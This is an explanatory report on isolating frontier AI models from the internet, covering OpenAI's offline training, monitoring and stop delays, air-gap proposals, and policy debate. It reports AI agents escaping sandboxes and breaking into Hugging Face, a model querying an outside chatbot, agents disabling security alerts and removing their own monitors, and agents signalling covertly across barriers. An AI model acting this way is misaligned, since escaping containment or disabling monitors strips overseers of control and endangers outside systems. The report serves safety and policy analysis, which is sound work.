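*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for live training. Its agent practiced on the open web, where it had to deal with slow servers, blocked requests and badly organized pages. It scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on fixed collections of documents, and up to 28.9 points higher than systems that relied on written instructions without this training. These are the largest gaps reported, and the agents differed in other ways too. Still, the figures suggest that practicing at all matters more than practicing on the live web.

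Both studies were about finding information. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing how well an agent can act on a website. It is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent is asked to buy, for example, a certain kind of shoe in a certain size and price range. The best agent completed 29% of the tasks, compared with 59% for human experts. The researchers then tried agents trained there on the real Amazon and eBay sites, and some of the agents' skill carried over.

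All these models were far weaker than OpenAI's, and the tasks were short. Longer tasks could show a larger gap. Suppose 2% of live pages do something that never happens in the stored copy, such as asking the visitor to log in again. An agent that opens five pages has about a 10% chance of encountering such a page, but one that opens 50 has a 64% chance. Whether this matters depends on how well the agent handles surprises, and a capable model might recover easily because it read about logins and error messages in the first stage of its training.

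OpenAI could measure the gap by training two copies of a weaker model on the same tasks, one on saved pages and one on the live web, and then testing both on the live web. A weaker model would be safer to connect to the internet, though the result might not hold for a stronger one.

Offline training could also cost less than training with a live connection. Sun and colleagues estimated that about 64,000 queries to a real search engine would cost $587, while producing the results with their 14-billion-weight model would cost $71. OpenAI has its own search index and much larger bills, so these amounts are a poor guide to its savings.

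### What the change cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure. The sentence is about securing the research environments, so it refers mainly to isolation. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring and alignment work at the time, and news reports often attribute the burden of all three to cutting off the internet.

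| Cost | What it paid for | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving workloads into stronger sandboxes | Isolation | Mostly temporary |
| Building the offline world and keeping it up to date | Isolation | Continuing |
| Computing power for agents that attack the defenses | Isolation | Continuing |
| Eleven-day pause in September | Mainly isolation | Temporary |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Isolation and monitoring | Temporary |
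| Delay to the largest planned training run | All three | Temporary |
| Computing power for monitoring | Monitoring | Continuing |
| More alignment training and testing | Alignment | Continuing |

The two pauses probably delayed a lot of work. They add up to 25 days, although they covered different sets of models and other research continued. Many jobs were stopped for longer, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra's training and testing workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, which means the shutdown had interrupted some of the research meant to make the models safer.

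OpenAI had to rebuild its system while hundreds of projects depended on it. A company that builds an isolated environment before it starts training would avoid much of the resulting delay.

The continuing costs of isolation are harder to estimate. Someone must keep collecting pages and building imitation applications, because old material alone won't prepare a model as well for current websites. OpenAI has also reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, in which its own agents attack its defenses to find weaknesses. It calls the amount substantial but has not given a figure. That computing power could otherwise have gone to training or to paying customers.

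Monitoring is the only item with a published percentage. OpenAI estimated that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. At 20%, a run that uses 1,000 processors for inference needs about 200 more for monitoring. A company that couldn't get more processors would have to reduce inference by about a sixth to make room for monitoring.

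Monitoring adds less than 20% to the computing power used in a whole training run, because the run also uses processors to adjust the weights. If inference accounts for 60% of a run's computing power, monitoring at the average rate of 20% adds 12% to the total.

Most of that 12% has little to do with disconnection. OpenAI introduced this monitoring for models that still had some internet access, and it also monitors models that its employees use with tools. If it reconnected its training runs, it would need at least as much monitoring as it does now. A developer estimating the overhead of isolation alone should leave the 20% out.

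Alignment work is a separate cost for the same reason, since a developer could do it whether or not its models were online. OpenAI now tests models for unsafe behavior at more stages of training and puts more effort into rewarding them for honesty about what they have done. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28 during the second pause, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

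### The connections that remained

A training cluster is hard to disconnect completely because many of the people and programs that run it are elsewhere. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the number of connections a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

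Researchers use metrics to see whether a run is going well and logs to find out what happened when it isn't. Authentication confirms that a person or program has permission to use a system. Monitoring also depends on some of this information reaching staff. A developer that cut every link would make its cluster safer in one respect, but nobody outside it could see what the models were doing.

OpenAI had teams of agents based on its most cyber-capable models attack the environment. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had limited internet access. They also found previously unknown flaws in other parts of the system, including the barriers that keep tasks apart. OpenAI fixed flaws, tightened its network restrictions and reported problems to the companies that make the software.

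All three links seem replaceable. Metrics and logs mostly travel outward, so a one-way link could carry them to another computer without letting replies in. A model might still hide data in its logs, but it couldn't use the link to browse the web or hold a conversation. Authentication requires a reply, so the developer would have to run that service inside the isolated network and update it there. Both changes would add maintenance work. Classified networks require similar work because they need their own copies of services that a public cloud normally provides.

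OpenAI said on X that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. This sounds more reassuring than the finding about "almost every" service, but both can be true, because the statement on X excludes routes that were difficult to use and routes that the monitors would have noticed. The exclusion matters because detection may not stop a model quickly. In the September lapse, the monitors noticed the model within minutes, but it still continued for more than two hours.

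Testing with AI agents is also limited because OpenAI can attack its defenses only with models it already has, while the defenses have to contain a model that is still in training and may become more capable than any of those. Running the tests continuously helps, because OpenAI can add each new model to the attacking team, but it will often have done the least testing with the model it most needs to contain.

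METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, said on October 23 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Their findings are a good reason to have outsiders review the system, and also to doubt that anyone has found all its flaws.

By November, OpenAI had described stronger barriers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and outer network controls cut the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed the system so that no single failure would give a model access. This works less well if several barriers rely on the same software, because one flaw could then defeat them all.

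Even this setup is well short of an air gap. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely, so commands go in and results come out over a network. Removing that link would mean moving research teams to the data centers.

### Monitoring when isolation fails

OpenAI wrote in November that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its monitoring starts with fairly simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use and can call in staff.

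OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But like Anthropic's test of its blocking software, the replay used an incident the company already knew about.

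In September the alert came quickly but a delay followed, and OpenAI has since tried to shorten such delays. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report of November 22, describes software that automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

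The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If somebody had given it as soon as the reviewer acknowledged the September alert, the model would have had about 16 minutes outside, counted from the chatbot's first reply, instead of almost two and a half hours. An automatic stop could save a few more minutes by removing the wait for a reviewer. In either case the model would have had time to send many messages, because detecting the problem causes the longest remaining delay.

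Agents can also change the software that monitors them. In early October, while doing programming work for employees, one OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitor. Clubic quotes OpenAI's explanation that both had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission. These agents were not in training, and the offline world did not apply to them. A developer can make such changes less likely by keeping the monitoring software where the agent has no edit access, which is a form of isolation.

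### When OpenAI might reconnect

OpenAI intends to train offline until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like. OpenAI attributed the policy to the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It can work on the first two, but the third depends on everyone who runs a website or a server, and many of them will never fix their security flaws.

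OpenAI wants to reconnect because it considers internet access useful for teaching models to browse and do other work on the web, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. The report says OpenAI also thinks this access gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems outside the company's control. If training on the stored copy works nearly as well, OpenAI will have little reason to take that risk. But if its agents fall behind those of competitors that train on live websites, it will be under pressure to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

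*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet" by a frontier model. OpenAI could still authorize a model to visit a list of approved sites. It is less clear whether a narrow leak would count as arbitrary access, though OpenAI considered the model's limited access in September serious enough to stop training.

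A more useful condition would include numbers. For example, OpenAI could promise to reconnect only after its systems had stopped several hundred staged escapes within a minute each, with outside reviewers choosing the methods. This threshold could fit naturally in the safety documentation OpenAI now wants for each frontier run. OpenAI already uses large-scale red-teaming as part of the evidence for deciding whether training can proceed, but it describes full safety cases as a goal it is working toward.

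As of November 18, OpenAI was still training frontier models without live internet access. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it. Models get wider access at each stage, so many of OpenAI's models will first use the live web while working for employees, who may be the first to discover what the models did not learn from the stored copy.

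## The scientists' call to air-gap models that can carry out cyberattacks

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided on their own which connections to cut. On October 13, 2026, between the two companies' announcements, hundreds of scientists published an open letter asking every organization that develops, deploys or tests AI models capable of cyberattacks to air-gap those models until there are agreed standards for connecting them safely.

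### What the letter asks for

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported about 400 signatories from 34 countries on the day of publication. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, counted 499 signatures on October 19.

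dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

- Organizations should immediately adopt very reliable containment and "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models".
- Governments and experts should help to set up an international body that standardizes safe ways to connect models and keeps a record of containment failures.
- Organizations must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

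The scientists want the body to develop methods that, "unlike air gapping, allow for greater access outside the sandbox". *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes another passage that recommends air gaps "in the short term". The scientists also want more alignment research, so that models behave more predictably. An air gap is useful in the meantime because it works even if nobody can predict what a model will try to do.

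According to InfoCom, the scientists want developers who keep a model connected to weigh what they let it do against their limited ability to predict its behavior. For example, a developer might let a model read public web pages but not submit forms.

The recommendation on air gaps sets no threshold for "cyber-capable". Almost any good coding model can find some software flaws, so a broad reading would cover most leading models, while a narrow one might cover only models at OpenAI's "Critical" level. The recommendation also applies to organizations that deploy models, including companies whose public services couldn't run behind an air gap. The word "default" presumably allows exceptions, but someone would have to decide who can grant them.

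The scientists also use "airgapping" loosely, to mean disconnecting from the internet. OpenAI's offline training might therefore meet their definition, although it is not a strict air gap.

### What a record of failures could add

The victims of a containment failure may not find out about it unless the AI's developer tells them. InfoCom reports that two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into during tests learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

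Toby Walsh, a signatory and the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, compares the proposed body to how the aviation industry learns from accidents. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports his view that countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations. That would make the body easier to set up, since governments that disagree about AI regulation may still want to know how AI safeguards fail.

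Reports could also help decide when a model no longer needs an air gap, if developers report how many tests they ran as well as how many went wrong. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, ten million similar tests would lead to more than 200 break-ins. A standard for connected models could require a much lower rate, although a good record with one model is limited evidence about a more capable one.

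### Whether researchers would have to move

People had been arguing about air gaps for weeks before the letter, and several of the main objections come from current or former OpenAI staff. Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher who, according to Fortune (2026), now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. In remarks that UNN relays, he said separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the extra security would justify such a large burden for a company acting alone.

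If a company had to move 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, the move would cost $100 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but if one researcher in five refused to go, it would lose 200 people who are hard to replace. The others would work more slowly if they had to carry every file in and out.

An air-gapped network can span more than one building. A company could link secure offices in different cities over private encrypted lines that have no connection to the internet, as the Pentagon already does with its classified networks. Researchers could stay in San Francisco, but they would need a second computer for email and web searches, and they couldn't run experiments from home. Each additional office would also increase the risk that someone accidentally connects the network to the internet.

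OpenAI's offline training mostly avoids the drawback that worries Adler, because researchers still work remotely. But software has to keep the model from using the researchers' connection.

### Training environments that keep changing

In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments that brought up his failure to secure the sandbox or asked why OpenAI didn't just disconnect its models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he answered that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments.

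OpenAI has since shown that it can train frontier models without the live internet, so the difficulties he described do not make disconnection impossible, but they help explain why it cost so much. They may also be a reason to prefer a physical air gap to software barriers. Suppose 2,000 researchers each change one environment every working day, and one change in 100,000 accidentally opens a route to the internet. The company would have a new leak about every 50 working days. The same mistakes would not cause leaks if the computers had no physical connection to the outside.

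The researchers would still need material from outside. If each of the company's 2,000 researchers requested one new file a week and an inspector took ten minutes to check it, the company would need about ten full-time inspectors. That is a small expense for a company of that size, but someone who needs a file at 6 p.m. on a Friday might have to wait until Monday. The inspectors would also have to understand the files well enough to reject a dangerous one.

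Constant change is less of a problem when a finished model only answers requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centers that would protect trained models from hostile states. It uses one-way links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says that organizations could build such centers now with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would be a serious obstacle for the OpenAI engineer's colleagues because they change their software all the time.

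### Signals between separated machines

Another objection is that models may be able to communicate even across a real air gap. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, describes a podcast interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown said that air-gapping would not be enough to prevent this. Dellinger accepts that this is technically possible but thinks people should deal with more realistic threats first.

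Dellinger's priorities seem right for now. A signal between two isolated machines does not reach the internet, and is useful only if something on the receiving machine is ready to interpret it. Hidden signals are also likely to be slow. At a hypothetical ten bits a second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years to send. But a 1,000-character message would take only 13 minutes, and a message of that length could be enough for two AI systems to coordinate.

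Brown's point therefore matters most when a developer relies on several models to work independently, for example when one checks another. In OpenAI's security tests, agents found a way to signal to each other across barriers. Engadget reports that OpenAI responded by adding monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate. A developer can also put the machines in different rooms, which is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the air gap.

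### Whether the incidents were just bad engineering

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computer science with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The disagreement is about what the incidents mean for the long-term danger of AI, and it does not settle whether developers should use air gaps.

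If the incidents were engineering failures, isolation is an obvious response, and it doesn't require a theory about the models' goals. Walsh, who is on the other side of the argument, said that basic measures, such as separating the test environment and giving systems fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches. The letter's signatories also describe the incidents partly as failures of ordinary cybersecurity.

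LeCun's view could still support a different remedy. If careful engineers can build a connected sandbox that works, a company could fix its mistakes and keep the benefits of internet access. In an interview for *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, partly blamed OpenAI's security and training practices. If he is right, other companies might not need such strict measures.

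Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed break-ins by their models, and OpenAI had another lapse in September after strengthening its defenses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that OpenAI's model sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The queries seem harmless, but OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, and it did not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just apply a quick patch. An air gap is attractive partly because it can prevent a whole class of mistakes that engineers would otherwise have to find one at a time.

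The disagreement with LeCun matters more for how long the air gap should last. If bad engineering is the whole problem, a developer could reconnect the model once outside experts had tested a better sandbox. If models also pursue goals their developers did not intend, a sandbox that holds today's model may fail with a more capable one, so developers would need progress in alignment too. Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that the researcher sees a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. The scientists want experts from both fields to help design the proposed body, which would need both kinds of expertise to set a sensible condition for reconnecting.

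### Getting security findings to the people who need them

The models covered by the letter can also help defenders, because the skill that lets them attack software also lets them find flaws that engineers should fix. These findings are useful only once they reach someone who can fix the flaws, so an air gap could delay the protection of computers outside it.

This problem came up before the letter, when Anthropic withdrew some of its models to comply with a US government directive. A group of signatories to an earlier appeal warned that limiting access to advanced defensive tools without clear justification could weaken US cyber defenses. According to UNB, they argued that other leading models and open-source systems had similar abilities. If so, attackers could use those systems while defenders waited for access to the best ones.

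Finding flaws in advance is fairly easy in isolation. An organization can bring in a copy of a program, let the model examine it, and send out a report. Suppose the model produces 100 reports a day, each 5,000 characters long including a suggested repair. Copying them by hand would take about 32 hours of typing a day, which is work for five typists. If the engineers who maintain the software need two hours to check and fix each flaw, they would need 200 hours for each day's reports. The air gap would therefore add relatively little to the total effort. But the reports describe unrepaired flaws, so the organization must keep the reports from attackers until the repairs are ready.

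OpenAI's recent tests give some support to this approach. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company said it had used its agents' discoveries to contribute fixes to open-source software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that tools built around its cyber models had made the company far more secure than it could have been without them. He has an interest in promoting the models, and OpenAI gave no figures. Still, people outside the company can benefit from what the agents found in OpenAI's research environments.

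Defending a network during an attack is harder from behind an air gap. According to The Irish Times (2026), Hugging Face said that OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in their attack. At one minute per action, a person would need about 283 hours to read the records. A model could read them much faster, but only if they reached it automatically.

A one-way link could carry those records to an isolated model, and a person could pass on its advice. An instruction to block one address takes a few seconds to type. This would probably work if the defenders needed only a few important decisions, but not if they had to change thousands of settings while the attacker kept adapting. The defenders could give a model control over their own network without connecting the model to the internet, but it might then damage the systems it was supposed to protect.

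In an open letter of August 27, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic called for developers to give defenders access to their most capable response models during major cyber incidents. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they also called for funding, training and hands-on support, especially for operators of critical infrastructure. RAND recommends its isolated data centers for emergency response, among other uses, so giving defenders access may be compatible with isolating the models. But a small water company can't wait for someone to install a one-way link during an attack, so developers and defenders would need to set up the connection, agree on who can use it and practice with it beforehand.

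### The cost of going first

Adler's doubts about a company acting alone raise a problem that better engineering can't solve. The company bears all the disadvantages of isolating its models, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Its rivals' models remain connected and can still carry out attacks.

Suppose five companies develop models that can carry out cyberattacks, and each would lose 10 units in money and time by isolating them. Each company that isolates its models makes a damaging attack less likely, which is worth 3 units to each of the five.

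| Companies that isolate | Result for each one that does | Result for each one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0 |
| One | −7 | +3 |
| Three | −1 | +9 |
| Four | +2 | +12 |
| All five | +5 | — |

Whatever the others do, a company gains 7 units by keeping its models connected, because it saves 10 and loses 3. But all five would be better off if they all isolated their models than if none did.

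A common rule could solve this if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeded the gain. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty in this example would have to be more than 14 units. The rule would also make isolation less harmful to a company, since much of the harm comes from falling behind rivals. A three-month delay matters far less if rivals have the same delay.

There is some evidence that deadlines weaken security. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues report that executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. They gave their account anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

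The example leaves out losses that fall mainly on the company whose model causes an incident, such as lawsuits or weeks of suspended training. These may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI cut connections though no rule required it. But both chose something less burdensome than a full air gap, which fits Babcock and colleagues' 2017 prediction about competition, and both can reverse their decisions. A company may be willing to adopt a moderate measure before its competitors do, but not one that requires its researchers to move.

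More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause. A shared requirement for air gaps would be narrower than a general slowdown, because developers that met it could keep training models.

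### Voluntary promises and existing law

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. The accord could still help if the companies used it to agree on what counts as isolation, because each could then compare its rivals' promises with its own. In the five-company example, however, a company that breaks its promise without penalty still gains 7 units, minus any damage to its reputation if it is found out.

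UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet* notes that no specific US federal law governs such models, and that the Trump administration prefers a voluntary code. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* predicts that voluntary restraint will give way to legal limits on releases, and then to rules for internal research, starting with proper sandboxing. It also predicts that opponents will argue that such rules would make the United States lose the race with China.

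That argument has some merit if a rule covers only American companies, because they would have to disconnect their models while foreign competitors stayed connected. The international body that the scientists propose could reduce this disadvantage if China took part. China has a reason to join, since a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI also got past the limits of a test environment, as InfoCom reports. Even a worldwide rule for developers would be hard to apply to open-source models, which anyone can download and run on a connected computer.

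The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on October 9 that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. This covers part of what the scientists want, but the Act does not make an air gap the default for models that can carry out cyberattacks. Regulators might achieve much the same result without a new law if they treated isolation as necessary to reduce risk, but Virkkunen's statement does not commit them to that.

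Her remark came four days before the letter, and other government action also began before it. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models for testing. On October 11, the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Both could make outside checks easier, but neither requires a developer to disconnect anything.

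OpenAI's offline training, which began before the letter, matches the scientists' advice to start without the internet. But OpenAI intends to decide for itself when to reconnect, whereas the scientists want an international body to set the standards for reconnecting. As Arab48 points out, the letter did not create that body or give it legal power over any laboratory.
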